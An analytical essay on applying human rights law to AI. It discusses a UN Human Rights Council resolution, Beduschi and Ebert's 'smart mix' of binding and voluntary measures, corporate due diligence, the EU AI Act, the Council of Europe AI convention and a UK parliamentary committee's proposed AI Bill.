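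In the resolution's long preamble, the Council recognises that AI can improve health care, education and research. It also lists dangers to privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, participation in public affairs, working conditions, the environment and languages that have few digital resources. It recommends that states and businesses carry out due diligence and impact assessments, and stresses meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. In the 23 operative paragraphs, which contain its decisions and requests, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to take appropriate measures against harm.

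The Swiss broadcaster La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) also reported firmer demands. According to La Télé, the Council wants a ban on any application that does not respect human rights, and human control of every decision involving AI. The Council will discuss AI again in June 2027, and the human rights office is to report within a year.

The resolution is soft law, which Shany had advised states to start with. Phrases such as "appropriate measures" also leave governments a lot of discretion. Shany welcomes the text but thinks it "falls short in several ways". Civil society groups made more specific criticisms in *HRC63* (2026), a statement that the International Service for Human Rights published the day after the Council adopted the resolution without a vote. They welcomed the Council's recognition of AI's effects on economic, social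 and cultural rights, which earlier documents on AI had often neglected. But they found too little on surveillance and on freedom of assembly and association, two of the freedoms that Beduschi had highlighted in 2020, and wanted stronger language on marginalised groups.

The office that Beduschi wants in the lead is also short of money. In June 2025, the High Commissioner told the Council that his office could not carry out some of the activities the Council had ordered for 2025 or 2026, and the Council adopted a decision expressing concern (UN Geneva, 2025). According to ISHR, cuts had affected about one in four of the UN's independent expert mandates on particular human rights themes by October 2026. The office can still write guidance with the money it has, but it would need far more staff to coordinate governments, standards bodies and companies worldwide.

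### Teaching human rights law to engineers

Beduschi had argued for training engineers two years before the brief, in *Technology dominates our lives*, a 2018 article for the news site The Conversation. She wrote that engineers rarely study human rights law, yet may interpret, apply or breach it with each line of code. She thought the EU's data protection law, which had just begun to require companies to design products with privacy in mind, was a good start but not enough.

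Her examples are choices that look purely technical. An engineer who uses arrests to measure crime in a multi-ethnic neighbourhood may treat people as guilty when no court has convicted them, contrary to the presumption of innocence. Another may combine income with location and unintentionally create a proxy for ethnicity, because people of one background often live near each other. An engineer who understood indirect discrimination would be more likely to notice either problem.

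People trained to notice a problem can't always solve it. Location data may reveal ethnicity but also help a program make a legitimate prediction, so a manager or customer may decide to keep it. An engineer who adapts another company's general-purpose model may have no say over the data its developer used. Training would therefore work better in a company where someone has the authority to delay or stop a product on human rights grounds.

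The UN has begun to offer practical help to people who already build AI. Its B-Tech project, which applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies, has produced a voluntary toolkit for considering human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) presents the toolkit as an answer to the familiar problem that people usually raise human rights only after a system is in use and has done harm. The UN human rights office and three partner organisations held an event on these questions in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the Global Dialogue ended.

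The most original idea in the 2018 article is "due process-by-design", which means building a product so that people can easily challenge its decisions. Beduschi gives the example of parents whom a local authority's opaque algorithm wrongly identifies as potential child abusers. She would also apply the idea to private insurance and loans, where customers could dispute an automated assessment before accepting an offer. A lender might, for example, show applicants the main reasons for a provisional decision, let them correct a wrong address or a debt they have already paid, and pass any remaining dispute to an employee who can change the result.

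Beduschi accepted that full disclosure of commercial algorithms might be neither possible nor desirable. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the data protection authority or a court must receive the information and decide how much she may see. The ruling gives people in the EU a basis for challenging such decisions, but the woman had to go to court after the refusal. With due process-by-design, she could have disputed the assessment while the phone company was still deciding.

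## What should companies be made to do, and what left voluntary?

In 2020, Beduschi argued for using human rights law because it is binding. But it binds states, and most AI comes from companies. The UN Guiding Principles do address companies, but they are soft law, so they are no more legally binding than a company's own ethics code.

Beduschi and Isabel Ebert took up this problem in a 2021 working paper, *The Relevance of the Smart Mix of Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. They propose reaching companies through the state, which has a positive obligation to protect people from harm by businesses. The state can meet that obligation with a "smart mix" of laws that bind companies and voluntary measures that support those laws.

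The paper builds on work by the UN's B-Tech project, which Ebert advised. B-Tech's *Bridging Governance Gaps in the Age of Technology* recommends that states combine regulation with guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, and include human rights due diligence in their rules for technology companies. It also warns states not to weaken human rights in the process. A law against online abuse, for example, could lead platforms to delete lawful criticism.

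Relying on states to regulate companies closes only part of the gap. Human rights treaties oblige governments to take appropriate measures but rarely specify which ones, so a government can accept the duty and still deny that it needs a new law on AI. Human rights law also does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, as the Guiding Principles acknowledge. If an American company's software harms someone in Kenya, that person may have to rely on Kenyan law and on Kenya's ability to enforce it against a foreign supplier.

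### Due diligence for an AI developer

Human rights due diligence requires a company to examine how its product could harm people, including those who never bought it. Ordinary risk management usually focuses on risks to the company itself, such as fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

The company that sold the crime-prediction program to the police would first commit publicly to respecting human rights, with its senior managers' approval, and put someone in charge of carrying out that commitment. It would then look for harm the program has done or could do, ideally before the first sale. Its engineers would test the program on records from different neighbourhoods and ethnic groups. They would also consult people who live where the police make most of their stops, since these people may foresee problems the engineers miss.

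If the company can't deal with every risk at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Suppose the program sometimes sends patrols to quiet streets and sometimes confuses two people with the same name. The police may complain more about the wasted patrols, but the name error could put an innocent person in a cell, so the company should fix that first.

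What the company should do about a harm depends on its part in it:

- **It causes the harm.** If the company unlawfully collected people's data to train the program, it should stop.
- **It contributes to the harm.** If a design flaw leads officers to stop minority residents without good reason, it should correct the flaw and press the police to change their practice.
- **Its product links it to the harm.** If the police use the list to watch journalists, although the contract forbids this, the company should use whatever influence it has. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract.

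The company must then check whether its measures work. Suppose officers stop 100 minority residents and 100 other people because of the program, and find evidence of an offence on 5 of the minority residents and 15 of the others. This suggests that the program lists minority residents on weaker grounds, although the company would also have to check whether officers search everyone equally thoroughly. The company should report publicly on what it finds and does. Where it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help provide a remedy. A complaints procedure would also let it hear from people its own tests missed.

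The process is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may have thousands of business customers and know little about what each one builds. The developer can still study foreseeable uses, forbid some and watch for signs of misuse, but it depends on its customers to examine the particular setting where the model is used. In either case, the company decides for itself which harms are severe and whether it has done enough, and nobody has to check those decisions unless the law requires it.

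### Why Beduschi and Ebert want both law and voluntary measures

Beduschi and Ebert do not expect legislation to be enough, because authorities often enforce it weakly and legislatures are slow to change it. They point to the early record of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest American technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. By mid-2021 it had fined only one of them, Twitter, for €450,000. The regulator has since become tougher, fining Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, so the early record may show a slow start more than a lasting weakness.

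The EU AI Act illustrates how slowly legislation moves. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the Act, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most duties for high-risk systems due later.

Companies can write voluntary codes much faster than governments can make laws, but Beduschi and Ebert observe that harm has persisted despite these codes. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which a company publishes ethics principles to look responsible or to discourage regulation, without changing what it does. Even when a company makes a voluntary commitment sincerely, it can drop it whenever it wants. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February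 2025, and no law obliged it to keep them.

Beduschi and Ebert's statistical evidence comes from Germany, where they report that only 22% of 455 companies carried out adequate human rights due diligence. In 2016, the German government asked companies to do this voluntarily, and it wanted at least half of those with more than 500 employees to comply by 2020. It commissioned a consortium led by the auditing firm Ernst & Young to measure compliance. Green (2020) reported that July, in *In Germany, voluntary monitoring of supply chain abuses 'has failed'*, that the 22% figure was preliminary.

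The final compliance rate was lower, at between 13% and 17% of companies, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020). The consortium gives a range because it used four weightings to make the sample more representative of large German companies.

This correction strengthens Beduschi and Ebert's argument, though the test was demanding. A company passed only if it had adequately introduced all five required elements: a policy statement, a procedure for identifying harm, measures against harm, public reporting and a grievance mechanism. The Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring the National Action Plan for Business and Human Rights (NAP)* (2020) counts a further 10–12% as "on the right track". But around half of the companies lacked the required risk analysis, so many had not taken the basic step of properly looking for harm. The survey covered large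 companies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI developers.

German Foreign Minister Heiko Maas said in July 2020 that many German companies were already dealing intensively with human rights, according to the broadcaster DW. But the governing parties had agreed in 2018 to legislate if voluntary commitment proved insufficient. In June 2021, the German parliament passed a law requiring large companies to carry out due diligence in their supply chains.

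Beduschi and Ebert see two uses for voluntary measures. The first is to prepare for regulation, as the German case illustrates. By the time the law required due diligence, the government had defined the steps involved, some companies had tried them, and the survey had shown where others struggled. Several companies had asked for international regulation so that they would face the same requirements everywhere.

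Voluntary measures can also accompany regulation. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act. More recently, the Council of Europe (2026) signed a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI.

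### Policy coherence and the UNGPs Compass

A mix of measures can fail if the measures contradict one another, so Beduschi and Ebert ask governments for more internal and external policy coherence. Internal coherence means consistency among a government's own departments and laws. It is missing if one ministry requires companies to carry out due diligence while another subsidises a surveillance company that has not done so. Geneva Academy's *New Working Paper Discusses the Relevance of Smart Mix of Measure*, the notice announcing the 2021 paper, presents coherence as a way to stop officials from working on AI in isolation.

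External coherence concerns a state's dealings with other countries, including trade and its work in international organisations. The AI Act falls short here because it forbids companies to sell certain systems in the EU but does not itself stop a European company from exporting them. Separate EU export controls cover some surveillance technology, though not everything the Act prohibits.

Beduschi and Ebert continued this work in a 2022 research brief, *Regulating Business Conduct in the Technology Sector*, which the Geneva Academy published with B-Tech. According to the Geneva Academy's *Aligning Regulations of Business Conduct in the Technology Sector with Human Rights*, the brief identifies prominent gaps between technology regulation and the Guiding Principles, and suggests how governments could close them. It also outlines B-Tech's plans to help policymakers do so.

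These plans led to the "UNGPs Compass", named after the common abbreviation for the Guiding Principles. The UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2022) held a session on the Compass that built on the brief, and described the Compass as a roadmap for governments to check whether their policies on technology companies fit the Guiding Principles. Ebert (2024) acknowledges in *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond* that expert focus groups contributed in autumn 2023.

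The UN human rights office has since turned the idea into a guide for legislators. As OHCHR's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* explains, it has four stages, which a government worried about discriminatory hiring tools could follow like this:

1. **Define the problem and the objective.** The government finds out which applicants the tools harm and how, and consults them as well as employers and developers.
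2. **Look for gaps in existing law.** It may find that equality law already forbids the discrimination, but that rejected applicants can't obtain the evidence to prove it.
3. **Choose a smart mix.** It could require developers to carry out due diligence and employers to disclose their use of the tools, while leaving the details of testing to an industry standard.
4. **Design oversight and accountability.** It decides who inspects the tools, who hears complaints and what happens to a company that fails to comply.

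The second stage could prevent unnecessary legislation. In this example, a new ban on discrimination would add little, but a right to see the test results might help applicants a great deal. Under the guide, governments should also distinguish between companies that cause harm, contribute to it or are only directly linked to it, and should prioritize the most severe risks.

The Compass lists due diligence obligations, liability rules, audits and certification among the options and recommends a proportionate mix, but it does not determine which measures should be compulsory. Two governments could both follow it and pass very different laws. Its emphasis on severity does suggest making due diligence compulsory where AI can cause people to lose their liberty, income or home, and leaving more to voluntary measures where mistakes are minor and easy to correct.

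### The EU's AI Act and due diligence directive

The AI Act also sets stricter duties for greater risks. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. Systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and deciding on welfare benefits, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbot providers must generally make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face few obligations, but the Act encourages their developers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, so its combination of binding and voluntary measures is recognisably a smart mix.

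The EU AI Act imposes a narrower duty on companies than the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights suggest, because a developer's duties under the Act depend largely on whether its product falls into a listed category. Under the Guiding Principles, every company should look for harm to human rights, including harm that no legislator foresaw. The Act comes closer to this kind of due diligence for high-risk systems, whose developers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life.

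Article 27 also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. It must also report the results to the supervisory authority. This applies to most public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

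The city council that wanted a CV-screening tool would therefore have to assess its effects on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain that bought the same tool would not, even though it might reject many more people. Article 27 also does not require organisations to consult the people affected, although consultation is an important part of due diligence.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. The bans have applied since February 2025.

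The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closer to the Guiding Principles in form, because it makes due diligence compulsory for companies in every industry. But the EU has narrowed it. The original 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and to postpone compliance until July 2029. They also dropped the EU-wide rules on when victims could sue a company for damages, so victims must rely on national law.

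Even for the companies it covers, the directive suits AI badly. It was designed for physical supply chains, so it mainly concerns a company's own operations and its suppliers. It could require a large developer to look into the working conditions of people abroad who label its training data. But after a sale it covers only distribution, transport and storage, not what customers do with the product, so it doesn't cover the harm caused when police use a crime-prediction program.

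### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025), an analysis of the Convention and the AI Act, treats both as attempts to promote innovation and competitiveness without sacrificing fundamental rights. The Convention is a treaty, so it imposes obligations on states and applies to companies only through them. This makes it closer to Beduschi and Ebert's approach than the AI Act is, because the Act regulates companies directly.

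The Convention requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must, where appropriate, consider the views of people whose rights could be affected. Like due diligence, the measures must be ongoing.

Negotiators disagreed over how far these obligations should extend to private companies. The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the Convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

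A state could use this flexibility to design a smart mix suited to its own legal system, or to leave most of its AI industry to voluntary codes. The Convention also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but signing did not make them parties. The Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

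### The British committee's proposal

The proposal most like Beduschi and Ebert's comes from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties. It began an inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The committee concludes that existing British law is "patchy and confused". It says that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

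The committee wants an AI Bill that would require due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the requirements would depend on a company's role in the supply chain and the gravity of the risk. These criteria closely match those in the Guiding Principles, which are a company's part in the harm and how severe the harm is. The Bill would also fill a gap in the AI Act, because the supermarket chain would have to consider applicants' rights before using its hiring tool.

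For the most dangerous uses, the members want Parliament to go beyond due diligence by banning some systems, after public consultation, and requiring prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that they want the ban to cover software that infers people's emotions. Prior approval would remove a weakness of due diligence, which leaves the company as the only judge of whether its product is safe enough to release. It would require a regulator with enough technical staff to assess products without long delays.

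The committee proposes a single independent regulator with powers to set codes of practice and punish companies that break the rules. Many British regulators already deal with some of AI's effects, but none coordinates the others, which is a failure of internal coherence in Beduschi and Ebert's sense. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it has no statutory powers.

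Technology companies showed some support for international regulation. Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. Uniform rules would save them money, as some German companies had also recognised. But companies risk little by supporting global rules while governments are far from agreeing on any, and that support does not commit them to backing a strict British law.

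The British government had already taken a different view of what human rights law required of it. In a written answer in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act. That Act lets people bring claims against public authorities, but generally not against private companies. The government can still argue that equality and data protection law cover companies well enough. A critic would have to refute this by showing that existing law leaves people without adequate protection, as the committee tried to do.

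The government had two months to respond to the committee. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group, which gave evidence to the inquiry, has since written to the Prime Minister with other organisations and experts, asking for regulation based on human rights.
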